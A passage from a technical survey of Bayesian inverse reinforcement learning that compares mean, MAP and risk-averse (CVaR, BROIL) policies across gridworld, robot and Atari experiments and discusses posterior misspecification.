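5. Score each action by how much better it is than the policy's average under each reward, add up these scores with the weights from step 4, and make actions with high totals more likely.

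Step 4 gives more weight to rewards under which the current policy does badly. Suppose the robot takes route B, λ is 0.5 and the tail is the worst 10%, which contains only w = -20. The weight of w = -20 rises from 0.1 to 0.55, while the weight of w = 0 falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of w = -2 from 0.3 to 0.15. The next update therefore favours actions that avoid the terrain. If the policy changes enough for other rewards to become the worst ones, the weights change too.

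Scoring a trajectory under many rewards takes extra computation but no extra time in the environment, which is often the slowest part of training.

As printed, step 4 can be noticeably wrong when there are few hypotheses, because it gives the full multiplier to a reward at the threshold even if only part of that reward's probability belongs in the tail. In one test, Javed and colleagues balanced a pole on a cart whose reward was b times its position, with seven equally likely values of b from -1 to 0.2. For each unit to the left of the centre, the mean reward is 0.4 and the lowest is -0.2. Under the exact objective for the worst 5%, moving left has positive value once λ exceeds 1/3. The printed rule gives the worst hypothesis a tail weight of 20/7 instead of 1, so λ must exceed 0.59. With hundreds of equally likely samples, the error would usually be small.

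### The point-mass test

A second test used a point robot that pushes itself towards a goal on a flat surface, with drag and random disturbances. At each step it receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from the goal. Grey regions of the map add an unknown reward b per step. They might represent grass that is easy to cross but could hide mud or holes.

| b | -500 | -40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
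| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean of b is +5, so entering the grey region is favourable on average. (The paper's formula subtracts b, which would make it a penalty. That contradicts its own description, so b is treated here as a reward.)

Javed and colleagues optimised for the worst 4%, where b is always -500. At high λ the robot went straight through the grey region, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided it, and at low λ it took a longer path that avoided almost all of it. Under the exact objective, a step in the region adds 5λ - 500(1 - λ), which is negative below λ = 0.99 and is about -273 at λ = 0.45. The robot still crossed part of the region at 0.45, which suggests either that going around would have greatly reduced the reward or that training had not found the best policy.

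Training was certainly imperfect at λ = 0, where the policy had both a lower expected return and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. An exact solution at λ = 0 would maximise CVaR, so its CVaR could not be the lower of the two. Javed and colleagues attribute the instability to the sharp cut-off in step 4, which gives a reward either the full tail weight or none. Close to λ = 0, rewards outside the tail contribute almost nothing to an update.

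They also tried the entropic risk measure, which replaces the cut-off with smooth weights. For a return X and a risk setting κ, it is

-(1/κ) log E[exp(-κX)].

As κ increases, the measure moves from the mean towards the worst case. Of the three routes, the robot takes B at κ = 0.01 and C at κ = 0.05. Removing CVaR's sharp cut-off made little practical difference in the point-mass test, where the results were similar except that the robot cut through the edge of the grey region at low λ.

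In both the cart and the point-mass tests, lowering λ generally improved tail performance but reduced expected return. These tests used a known distribution over rewards, so they did not evaluate inference, though Javed and colleagues also applied the algorithm to rewards inferred from demonstrations.

### Penalising spread

A simpler way to add caution is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the mean return. With a normal posterior, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is equivalent to using CVaR, which for the worst 5% is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. With other posteriors, the penalty counts unexpectedly high returns as risk, as Liampas's variance penalty did, so it can reject a policy that is better under every hypothesis.

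Suppose the unfamiliar terrain can only help, and w is 0, 2 or 20 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Route A is then better than route C by at least 5 under every hypothesis.

| Route | Mean return | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 11.7 | -9.5 | -3 |
| B | -2.4 | 5.9 | -8.3 | -5 |
| C | -8 | 0 | -8 | -8 |

The penalty selects route C, and CVaR selects route A. CVaR never ranks a policy below another that does worse under every candidate reward. This is one of the conditions that define a coherent risk measure, and CVaR meets all of them. VaR fails a different condition, which requires that the measured risk of a combination never exceed the sum of the individual risks.

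Variance causes further problems when it comes from randomness in the environment. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) points out that a planner who has been unexpectedly lucky early on may seek losses to keep the variance small. It also proves that finding the policy with the highest mean under a limit on variance is NP-hard in some cases. When the variance comes only from uncertainty about the reward, it is a convex quadratic function of the occupancy, so a solver can easily subtract it.

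### Who sets the risk level

The posterior doesn't determine λ or the share. Brown and colleagues leave the choice to the user and expect it to depend on the application. They consider it reasonable to optimise the tail alone for the car that meets an unknown object, though they warn that even a car needs some weight on expected return, or it may never merge. They would give expected return more weight for the vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar floor pattern.

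The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. The owner of the vacuum cleaner benefits if it works quickly and pays if it damages the carpet, so the owner can reasonably choose the setting. A passenger who makes a car less cautious saves time but puts pedestrians at risk, which is a good reason for a manufacturer or regulator to set a minimum level of caution, whatever the passenger prefers.

The parameters that set the level of caution are hard to interpret, even in a simple rule. Ellis and colleagues give each terrain its mean weight for their ground robot, unless the terrain's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, in which case it gets the lowest weight allowed. They measure uncertainty by entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior and a threshold of 0.99, the weights were -0.26 for grass and -0.69 for mud. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 changed both to the minimum of -2, so the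 weights no longer distinguished a terrain that the demonstrator had mostly avoided from one that was absent from the demonstrations.

Tuning the setting by trial and error requires a way to score the results. In two of their experiments with demonstrations, Javed and colleagues reported that λ worked best at 0.8 for a robot that collected rubbish and at 0.3 for a boxing game. They could identify these values because they knew each task's true objective, which a user who has only demonstrations doesn't know.

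A more practical approach is to solve the problem for many settings and show the user the resulting policies. Brown and colleagues do this for the machine-replacement problem by plotting expected return against CVaR. In the three-route example, every setting leads to route B or route C. With CVaR taken over the worst 20%, the user would have to decide whether an extra 0.4 in expected return is worth a CVaR that is 8 lower.

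## Experiments that compare the choices

Most evidence about how the choices perform comes from simulations, where researchers can hide the true reward from the learner and use it afterwards to score the learner's policy. This isn't possible with demonstrations alone. Three of the four studies below score policies on a true objective. The first scores them only on the posterior, but its environment is the simplest and shows the differences between policies most clearly.

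### One demonstration and two colours

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a small grid of red and white cells with a goal in the bottom right corner. The learner doesn't know the reward of either colour and sees one demonstration, which reaches the goal on white cells only. This suggests that red is worse than white, but not by how much. In the top right of the grid, where the learner has no demonstrated actions to follow, the shortest way to the goal crosses red, and whether to take it depends on how much worse red is.

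Bayesian inference with β = 10 produced 2,000 sampled rewards. Brown and colleagues scaled each one so that the squares of its two weights summed to 1, and used the worst 5% for CVaR.

| Method | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | Takes the shortcut through red cells |
| Maximum entropy | Highly random; sometimes crosses red and sometimes moves away from the goal |
| Linear program of Syed and colleagues, adapted | Avoids red, but is so random that it doesn't always reach the goal quickly |
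| CVaR of the return | Takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| CVaR of the margin over the demonstrator | Avoids red completely |

The last two rows use λ = 0, so the expected return does not affect their policies. As λ rises, the policy in the last row becomes more likely to cross red, and at λ = 1 it is the mean-reward policy.

A policy optimised only for bad cases still crosses red. Every route crosses white cells, so returns are lowest under rewards that penalise white heavily. Because of the scaling, those rewards make red only slightly worse than white, so the best response to them is to take as few steps as possible.

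A simplified example without discounting shows the effect. Suppose two rewards are equally likely and both are scaled as in the experiment. Each route then has two possible returns, and the worst 5% contains only the lower one. The demonstrator crossed five white cells.

| Quantity | White -0.6, red -0.8 | White -0.28, red -0.96 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of shortcut (1 red cell, 2 white) | -2.00 | -1.52 | -2.00 |
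| Return of detour (5 white cells) | -3.00 | -1.40 | -3.00 |
| Shortcut's margin over the demonstrator | 1.00 | -0.12 | -0.12 |
| Detour's margin over the demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CVaR of the return selects the shortcut, because the detour's return is very low if white cells have very negative rewards. The margin subtracts the demonstrator's return, which cancels this loss because the demonstrator incurred it too. The remaining risk is that red cells are much worse than white ones, so CVaR of the margin selects the detour.

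The scaling matters as much as the reference point. If both rewards were rescaled to give white a value of -1, red would be worth -1.33 or -3.43, with the ratio of red to white unchanged in each reward. The shortcut would then return -3.33 or -5.43 and the detour -5 in either case, so CVaR of the return would also select the detour.

In one state, the CVaR policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the value of β, which leaves some probability that the demonstrator made a mistake. With a much larger β, the policy matches every demonstrated action.

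The comparison sorted each policy's returns over the 2,000 sampled rewards. Both versions of BROIL did much better than maximum entropy and the linear program. This is weak evidence that BROIL works better in practice, because BROIL optimises expected return and CVaR over those same samples. For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, no other policy can beat BROIL's policy on both measures.

The competing methods were also at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues let the linear program's weights take either sign, which makes it copy the demonstrator's feature counts, as happened with MWAL. Those counts are a poor guide in the top right of the grid. They tested maximum entropy with its own stochastic policy instead of planning with its reward, so some of its poor performance comes from random actions.

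### Mean and MAP rewards in Atari games

The second study trained agents on both the mean and the MAP reward and recorded their scores in real games. It used Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the method of Brown and colleagues that learns from rankings of whole demonstrations. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two demonstrations under a candidate reward, the second ranks higher with probability

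exp(βR₂) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)).

For each of five games, the learner received 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by score. It saw the ranking, which gives 66 pairs, but not the scores. A neural network reduced each short sequence of screens to 64 features, and the learner drew 200,000 samples of the weights on those features. Brown and colleagues then trained one agent on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward, each for 50 million frames, and averaged each agent's score over 30 episodes. The table also includes T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward to the rankings by maximum likelihood.

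| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 |

Both rewards led to better play than the best demonstration in every game. The gaps between the mean and MAP in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders could be due to chance. In Beam Rider, each average has a standard error of about 370, which is as large as the gap. A second evaluation in the paper's appendix reverses the order, with 5,736.8 for the mean and 5,283.0 for MAP.

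Only Enduro and Seaquest have gaps clearly larger than the variation between episodes. Even for these two, each average comes from 30 episodes with the same agent, so it doesn't measure how much the results might change with another training run.

Enduro is a racing game in which the player gains a point for passing a car and loses one for being passed. The mean reward led to a score more than three times that of the MAP reward. (Two appendix tables swap the labels, but a separate evaluation gives 496.7 for the mean and 133.6 for MAP, which supports the main table.) One likely explanation is that 66 rankings were too few to determine 64 weights well. The prior was flat apart from a limit on the worst demonstration's return, so the MAP reward was the sample that fitted the rankings best. Many other samples probably fitted almost as well, and averaging them would cancel some of their errors.

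But the gap depended on the features the network learned. Brown and colleagues had trained their network on several tasks, such as predicting the next screen and reconstructing the current one. When they trained it only to reproduce the rankings, the two rewards scored 472.7 and 479.3 in Enduro. T-REX, which also uses a single best-fitting reward, scored higher than either. The original gap therefore shows that the MAP reward can fail badly with a particular set of features, but it doesn't show that the mean is generally three times better.

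### Policies that do nothing

Brown and colleagues also used the posterior to evaluate finished policies. They calculated each policy's return under every sampled reward, then reported the mean and the 5th percentile (the 5% value at risk). The policies included four agents at different stages of training on the true score and one that never pressed a button.

| Game and policy | Predicted mean return | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
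|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of the four agents | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | -1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best of the four agents | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, trained on MAP reward | 98.2 | -370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest, best of the four agents | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

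In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. The mean reward for each of those steps is about 0.001, compared with 0.019 for the best of the four agents, but it adds up to a higher total. The prior excluded any reward under which the worst demonstration had a negative return, so the learned rewards tended to be positive at each step, which favoured longer games.

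A very long game also multiplies the uncertainty about each step. Under some samples, doing nothing has a slightly negative reward, which over 99,994 steps produces a 5th percentile of -1,557.1. Of these policies, the one that does nothing ranks first by predicted mean and last by 5th percentile.

In Breakout, the 5th percentile of predicted return wrongly ranked the agent trained on the MAP reward below a policy that never releases the ball. The agent scored 401, while the best demonstration scored only 32 and never reached the upper layers of bricks. The rankings were therefore consistent with hitting those bricks being bad, and the agent's 5th percentile was -370.2. The predicted mean correctly ranked the agent first.

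Brown and colleagues then added two games to the rankings, placing one by the MAP agent above all 12 demonstrations and one by the do-nothing agent below them. When they reran the inference, the MAP agent had a predicted mean of 606.8 and a 5th percentile of 289.1, while the do-nothing agent had -5.0 and -13.5. Both measures now correctly ranked the MAP agent higher.

In Seaquest, the predicted mean and the 5th percentile both initially ranked doing nothing first. The 5th percentile can reveal a bad policy only if enough of the sampled rewards penalise it, and almost all of them rewarded doing nothing. Adding one ranking of a 3,000-step segment in which the player did nothing changed the do-nothing policy's predicted mean to -321.7 and its 5th percentile to -578.2.

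The bias towards long games also affected human demonstrations. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier without firing had a predicted mean of 83.0 and a 5th percentile of 39.0. Another player, who shot only the aliens in alternate columns, scored 315 points but had values of 56.2 and 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the second player was slightly ahead on both measures.

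Using a low percentile doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting errors that most of the sampled rewards share. In a 2,000-step test on Beam Rider, the agent trained on the MAP reward had a higher mean and 5th percentile return across the sampled rewards than an agent trained on the true score, even though the agent trained on the true score earned more than three times as many points. Both measures did flag a third agent, which avoided enemy fire by moving back and forth and scored almost nothing.

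In these tests, Brown and colleagues used the 5th percentile only to evaluate policies, so the results don't show what an agent trained to maximise it would have learned.

### Collecting trash, reaching and boxing

Javed and colleagues trained risk-averse agents with their version of BROIL for continuous tasks. They inferred the posterior with Bayesian REX, then compared BROIL with planning on the mean reward and on the maximum-likelihood reward. The first two tasks were a simulated robot that collects trash and an arm that reaches for a target.

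| Task and measure | Maximum likelihood | Mean reward | BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot, pieces collected | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
| TrashBot, steps in grey border | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Reacher, steps at target | 16.8 ± 30.4 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |
| Reacher, steps in uncertain region | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. TrashBot has 100 steps per episode and Reacher has 200.

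TrashBot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. Its reward has three features: being in the white area, being in the grey border and picking up a piece of trash. The learner saw only three pairs of demonstrations, with one preferred in each pair. Being in the white area was strongly correlated with being preferred, so the learner could easily mistake being there for the goal.

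The learned weights reflect this ambiguity. The maximum-likelihood reward gave a high weight to trash and a small positive weight to the white area, while the mean reward weighted them roughly equally. With roughly equal weights, trash adds little to the total because the robot can earn the white-area reward at every step but picks up trash only occasionally. For example, if both weights are 0.4, staying in the white area for 100 steps is worth 40, and picking up eight pieces of trash adds 3.2.

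Javed and colleagues found that BROIL's posterior contained many rewards with a negative weight on the white area. Under those rewards, staying there without collecting anything gives a poor return, which increased the incentive to collect trash.

But this doesn't explain why planning with the mean reward should fail. New trash always appears in the white area, so the robot can collect it without giving up any white-area reward. The best policy for the mean reward would therefore also collect as much trash as possible. The agent that collected 1.6 pieces probably hadn't found that policy. Javed and colleagues suggest that the maximum-likelihood agent got stuck at a local maximum. So TrashBot may show that BROIL's objective is easier to train on, rather than that the mean reward has the wrong optimum. Behavioural cloning, which copied the preferred demonstrations, collected 3.4 pieces, more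 than the agents trained on the mean or maximum-likelihood reward.

Reacher is a better test of behaviour outside the demonstrations. The arm has to reach a target on a table that also has an uncertain region. In the five pairs of demonstrations, this region was never near the target and the arm never entered it. Javed and colleagues then moved the target around, so that the region was sometimes in the way.

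All the sampled rewards gave the target a strongly positive weight, but their weights for the uncertain region ranged from -1 to 1. Both the mean and the maximum-likelihood reward happened to give the region a positive weight, so agents trained on either had an incentive to enter it, even when it wasn't on the way to the target.

The demonstrations never included the region, so that positive sign can't have come from them. If the prior is symmetric, the exact posterior mean is zero, but Javed and colleagues kept only 20 samples, so the sample mean could easily be positive by chance. If the sampled weights were spread evenly between -1 and 1, the standard error of their mean would be 0.13. For maximum likelihood, the sign probably depended on where the optimisation started, as with the weight for water in the earlier example.

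If the region's mean reward were exactly zero, the arm would have no reason to seek out the region but would still cross it whenever that was quicker. BROIL avoids the region because some of the sampled rewards heavily penalize entering it. With λ = 0.15 and the worst 10% as the tail, those rewards dominate its objective.

Javed and colleagues had already tested the arm with a known distribution of rewards. Each sampled reward gave the region a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise. Entering the region was worth 1.4 on average, yet the arm entered it less often as λ fell. BROIL therefore avoids such a region even when it is probably beneficial. The later test counted steps in the region as a failure, so this caution could only improve the result.

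The third task was the Atari game Boxing, with three ranked pairs of demonstrations. The features recorded whether the agent hit its opponent, got hit or kept its distance. The mean and maximum-likelihood rewards both gave a high weight to landing hits and little to being hit, so agents optimising them stayed close to the opponent. BROIL also took account of sampled rewards that penalised being hit. The true score is hits landed minus hits taken. BROIL averaged 23.9, with a standard deviation of 13.5, while the five other methods averaged between -15.0 and 1.7.

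### How far to trust the margins

The differences in TrashBot and Boxing are large, but Javed and colleagues compared BROIL with the other methods on these tasks using the λ that had worked best for it. Setting λ = 1 gives the mean reward, so trying several values and keeping the best favours BROIL. A user who has only demonstrations couldn't choose λ this way.

The experiments used ten agents per method for TrashBot but only three for Reacher and Boxing. In Reacher, the time spent at the target varied so much that the gap between BROIL's 102.0 steps and the mean reward's 94.5 is weak evidence of a real difference. The difference in steps inside the uncertain region is more convincing, because the learned weights explain it.

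The small sample of rewards also makes the estimate of the tail unreliable. For TrashBot, the worst 5% of 20 samples is a single reward. With λ = 0.8, the best setting for this task, BROIL gives that reward a weight of 0.24 and each of the other 19 a weight of 0.04. Another 20 samples could have a quite different worst reward.

In a second set of TrashBot results, reported in the appendix, BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey border, compared with 0.1 in the main results. The agent trained on the mean reward spent only 1.2 steps in the border. BROIL's advantage in collecting trash therefore appears in both sets of results, but its advantage in avoiding the border appears only in the main results.

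### When the posterior is nearly exact

An August 2026 study by Bajgar and colleagues comes closest to isolating the choice between the mean and CVaR. They generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids and drew each cell's reward from a normal distribution. For each grid, the learner received five demonstrations of five steps each from an expert with β = 2, so the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells.

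They then inferred the posterior with three methods. ValueWalk is a slow sampling method that gives a nearly exact posterior on grids this small. QVIRL is their own faster approximation. AVRIL is an older approximation that is much less accurate and too confident. For each method, they found one policy that maximised the mean return and one that maximised CVaR for the worst 10%.

| Posterior and policy | Return under true reward | Mean return under ValueWalk posterior | CVaR under ValueWalk posterior |
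|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | -22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | -86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
| Optimal for true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | -4.1 ± 4.5 |

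On this scale, a random policy scores 0 under the true reward and the optimal policy scores 100. Returns under the posterior can exceed 100, because other sampled rewards may allow higher returns than the true one. The figures after ± are standard errors.

With the nearly exact posterior, the mean policy scores 75.4 and the CVaR policy 75.8, a difference far too small to show that CVaR is better. If the true rewards come from the prior and the posterior is exact, no policy can have a higher expected return than the one that plans with the mean reward. This is only approximately true here, because each grid's returns are rescaled by that grid's best return. Any loss in average score from CVaR's caution was too small to detect with 100 grids.

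The benefit was also small. CVaR planning raised the average return in the worst 10% of the posterior by 2.2 but lowered the mean return by 4.4. One reason may be that normally distributed rewards rarely include extremely low values, so a policy that is good on average rarely does very badly. Both policies can also rely on the cells where the expert's behaviour was informative.

The cautious CVaR policy's average true return was similar to the mean policy's and no lower, and its returns varied less from grid to grid. Multiplying the standard errors by the square root of 100 gives a standard deviation across grids of 13 for the CVaR policy and 18 for the mean policy.

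The last row of the table resembles the Breakout result. The policy that is optimal for the true reward has a CVaR of -4.1 under the posterior because it crosses cells about which the demonstrations provide very little information. Those cells are worth crossing, but the demonstrations don't show that, so a cautious planner would reject the policy.

The results are different with approximate posteriors. With QVIRL, CVaR planning lowered the true return by 3.9 and improved the CVaR under the ValueWalk posterior by only 0.7. With AVRIL, the mean policy did worse than random, at -22.2, while the CVaR policy scored 36.7. Bajgar and colleagues write that CVaR planning lowered the mean return for all methods, but with AVRIL it raised the mean return from 5.4 to 27.1. CVaR planning helped most with AVRIL, the worst posterior, but the result was still far below what either policy achieved with a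 good posterior.

### Why the studies disagree

Caution clearly helped in Reacher and Boxing, made almost no difference with the ValueWalk posterior, and would have ruled out the best Breakout agent. Much of this variation comes from how much reward the unfamiliar part of each environment actually offered.

The three routes from the earlier example show how much this matters. The table gives each choice's average return in three kinds of test.

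| Test | MAP (route A) | Mean (route B) | Worst case (route C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w drawn from the posterior each time | -8.2 | -7.6 | -8.0 |
| w always 0 | -3 | -5 | -8 |
| w always -20 | -43 | -25 | -8 |

Each choice does best in one of the three tests, although the robot has the same posterior in all of them. The first row is similar to the random grids of Bajgar and colleagues, where the unfamiliar cells can be good or bad and the averages are close. The second row corresponds to the upper bricks in Breakout, because the player should hit them. The third corresponds to Reacher, because the test counts any time in the unfamiliar region as a failure.

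Caution therefore tends to work when a test includes a hidden danger, but not when the hidden feature is valuable. Neither result shows which choice is better for a user who doesn't know what the unfamiliar terrain contains. To find that out, researchers have to vary the true reward across many environments, as in the random grids, and should report the worst outcomes as well as the average.

None of the four studies compares all the main choices in this way. Javed and colleagues test maximum likelihood, the mean and a risk-averse policy against the same true objective, but use only one true objective per task. Bajgar and colleagues vary the true reward but leave out MAP. The only worst-case planner is the adapted linear program in the BROIL experiment, which had no true reward to score it against.

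## When the posterior is wrong, and what more demonstrations add

Every method of choosing a policy from the posterior inherits the posterior's errors, and caution offers limited protection. A CVaR planner can multiply a bad reward's probability several times over, but it still gives no weight to a reward whose posterior probability is zero. If the robot with three routes had left w = -20 off its list, even its worst-case policy would be route A or B, which return -43 and -25 if w is -20.

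A posterior can be wrong because the computation is inaccurate, because the expert doesn't behave as the learner assumes, or because the learner's features leave something out.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Bajgar and colleagues measured computational errors on the same 100 random grids in which they compared mean and CVaR policies. For each state they calculated a 90% credible interval, a range to which the posterior gives 90% probability, and checked how often it contained the true reward. They did the same for the expert's action probabilities.

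| Method | True reward inside the interval | Expert's action probability inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (slow, nearly exact) | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% |

If AVRIL's intervals were centred correctly and the errors were normally distributed, 52% coverage would mean that its standard deviations were 43% of the correct size. If the correct posterior for w on the three routes is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the average w in the worst 5% is -4.1, and a CVaR planner takes route C. With a standard deviation 43% as large, or 0.86, that average is -1.8, and the planner takes route A, as it would using the mean reward.

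An interval of the wrong width therefore harms cautious planners most. It doesn't change the mean reward or, if the posterior is normal, the MAP reward. Planners using any of these approaches are harmed if the interval is in the wrong place. AVRIL's estimates were also biased towards the prior mean, which helps explain why its mean policy did worse than random while its CVaR policy did better.

Good coverage alone doesn't make a posterior useful. The true rewards in this test came from the prior, so the prior's own 90% intervals would have contained them 90% of the time without any learning. QVIRL's posterior was much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's was, so QVIRL did learn from the demonstrations. The test also gave every method the right prior and β, so it didn't measure the effect of errors in either.

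### One Q-function or many

AVRIL trains one network to output a mean and a variance for each reward, and another to output a single Q-value for each action. A penalty encourages the two networks to agree, since a reward is a Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. But a single Q-function implies a single reward function, so the penalty narrows the distribution over rewards towards one point. If the penalty is too weak, the distribution returns to the prior. Bajgar and colleagues chose the penalty strength that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids, so careless tuning doesn't explain AVRIL's poor coverage.

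QVIRL keeps a joint normal distribution over the Q-values. Suppose an action's Q-value and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 2, and γ = 0.9. The reward then has a standard deviation of 2.7 if the two values are independent, and 0.9 if their correlation is 0.9. The correlations matter because demonstrations reveal differences between Q-values but not their overall level.

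Training adjusts the network to minimise

loss = -Σ log P(a | s) + KL(distribution over rewards, prior),

where the sum runs over the demonstrated actions and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Each term needs an approximation:

- The probability of an action has to be averaged over the uncertain Q-values. With two actions, QVIRL approximates this by dividing the difference between their mean Q-values by √(1 + 3β²v/π²), where v is the variance of the difference. If β = 1, the mean difference is 2 and v = 4, the better action gets a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.88.
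- The value of the next state is the highest of several normal variables, which isn't itself normal. QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable, using a method that Charles Clark published in 1961 to match the mean and variance for two actions at a time. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the replacement has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83.

In a small grid, the KL term includes every state, and Bayes' theorem fixes its weight relative to the first term. In continuous environments, it includes only a sample of states, and the user has to choose the weight. Good coverage in grids therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage in larger tasks, where no exact posterior is available for comparison.

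Expert actions that the learner hasn't seen provide a partial check, because they test predictions only in states that the expert visits. In the Atari game Pong, the log-likelihood of these actions was -2.1 under QVIRL and -8.8 under AVRIL.

### An expert who does not fit the model

Even an exactly computed posterior is wrong if the likelihood misdescribes the expert. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong rule for how the expert behaves. They ask which wrong assumptions still lead the learner to a reward equivalent to the true one.

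| Assumed expert | Errors that keep the same optimal policies | Errors that keep the same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Entropy-regularised | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the randomness bonus only |
| Optimal | None | None |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same results for the Boltzmann-rational and optimal experts. These results favour the Boltzmann model, which tolerates many kinds of mistake but not a bad habit. If a driver usually takes a slower road because it is familiar, the best action is no longer the most frequent one, and the learner concludes that the slower road is better.

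A wrong β leaves the ranking unchanged only because the learner can compensate by rescaling all the rewards together, which it can't do if it has fixed the reward of a step at -1. For the expert who crosses an unfamiliar cell on one trip in ten to save two steps, the most likely value of w is -4.2 with the correct β of 1. If the learner assumes β = 5, it gets -2.4, and the robot with three routes takes route B instead of C.

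None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. If the learner assumes γ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.99, potential shaping that cancels at 0.9 leaves a remainder at 0.99. For a state with a potential of 100, this remainder is a false penalty of about 9 per visit. A learner that makes the same mistake when planning can still imitate the expert in the original environment, because the two errors cancel there, but they may not cancel in a new environment.

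These theorems require exact equivalence. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking, but left the analysis for later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replace this requirement with conditions under which the error stays below a chosen threshold.

When data is limited, overestimating the expert's reliability is especially harmful for cautious planners. Suppose the learner starts with the usual probabilities for w = 0, -2 and -20, and the expert then crosses the unfamiliar cell once by mistake. The last three columns show the route the robot takes afterwards.

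| Assumed β | Probability of w = -20 after the crossing | Mean | MAP | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | A | A | C |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | A | A | A or B |

At β = 1, a single lapse nearly rules out the dangerous hypothesis, so the CVaR planner is no longer cautious. A worst-case planner that considers all three values would still take route C, but one that draws its values from the posterior would almost never include -20.

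### Mistaken beliefs and hidden rules

An expert may also choose well given false beliefs. Suppose someone avoids a safe bridge. Crossing it may have a reward of -5 for them, or they may think there is a 10% chance of a fall worth -50. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but a robot that knows the bridge is safe should avoid it only if the first is true.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the expert's reward and beliefs together, with a prior that favours beliefs matching the recorded transitions. Although they compute a MAP estimate, the learner becomes cautious outside the data if the prior treats the expert's beliefs as highly accurate. Their training objective raises the return of the expert's recorded behaviour relative to the return the learner could get in its estimated environment. Pessimistic transition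 probabilities help by lowering the learner's return, and the recorded transitions rule them out only in familiar states. The learner therefore plans for the worst transitions elsewhere. On simulated robots, this worked better than earlier methods that also learn from a fixed dataset.

Experts may also obey rules that the learner doesn't know about. If the learner considers only rewards, it interprets a forbidden room as one with a finite penalty. With the posterior mean of -7.2 from the example of ten detours, a robot would enter the room whenever that saved at least eight steps. Hidden rules are a greater problem for the mean reward than for a worst-case planner, which stays out if the designer has set a low enough limit. The MAP reward may keep the robot out or let it in, depending on where the prior puts the peak.

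Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assume that the task reward is known and only the rules are hidden, and note that different sets of rules can explain the same demonstrations. Some earlier methods assess a whole path by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are safe. If each of 100 steps is 95% likely to be safe, the product is 0.6%, so the agent may avoid almost everything the expert didn't do. A high task reward can have the opposite effect and draw the agent through states that may be unsafe. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead try to keep Q-values outside the demonstrations from exceeding a target taken from the nearest demonstrated state. This gives the agent less reason to enter unfamiliar states, but it can still learn how to get back from them.

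### Features that leave something out

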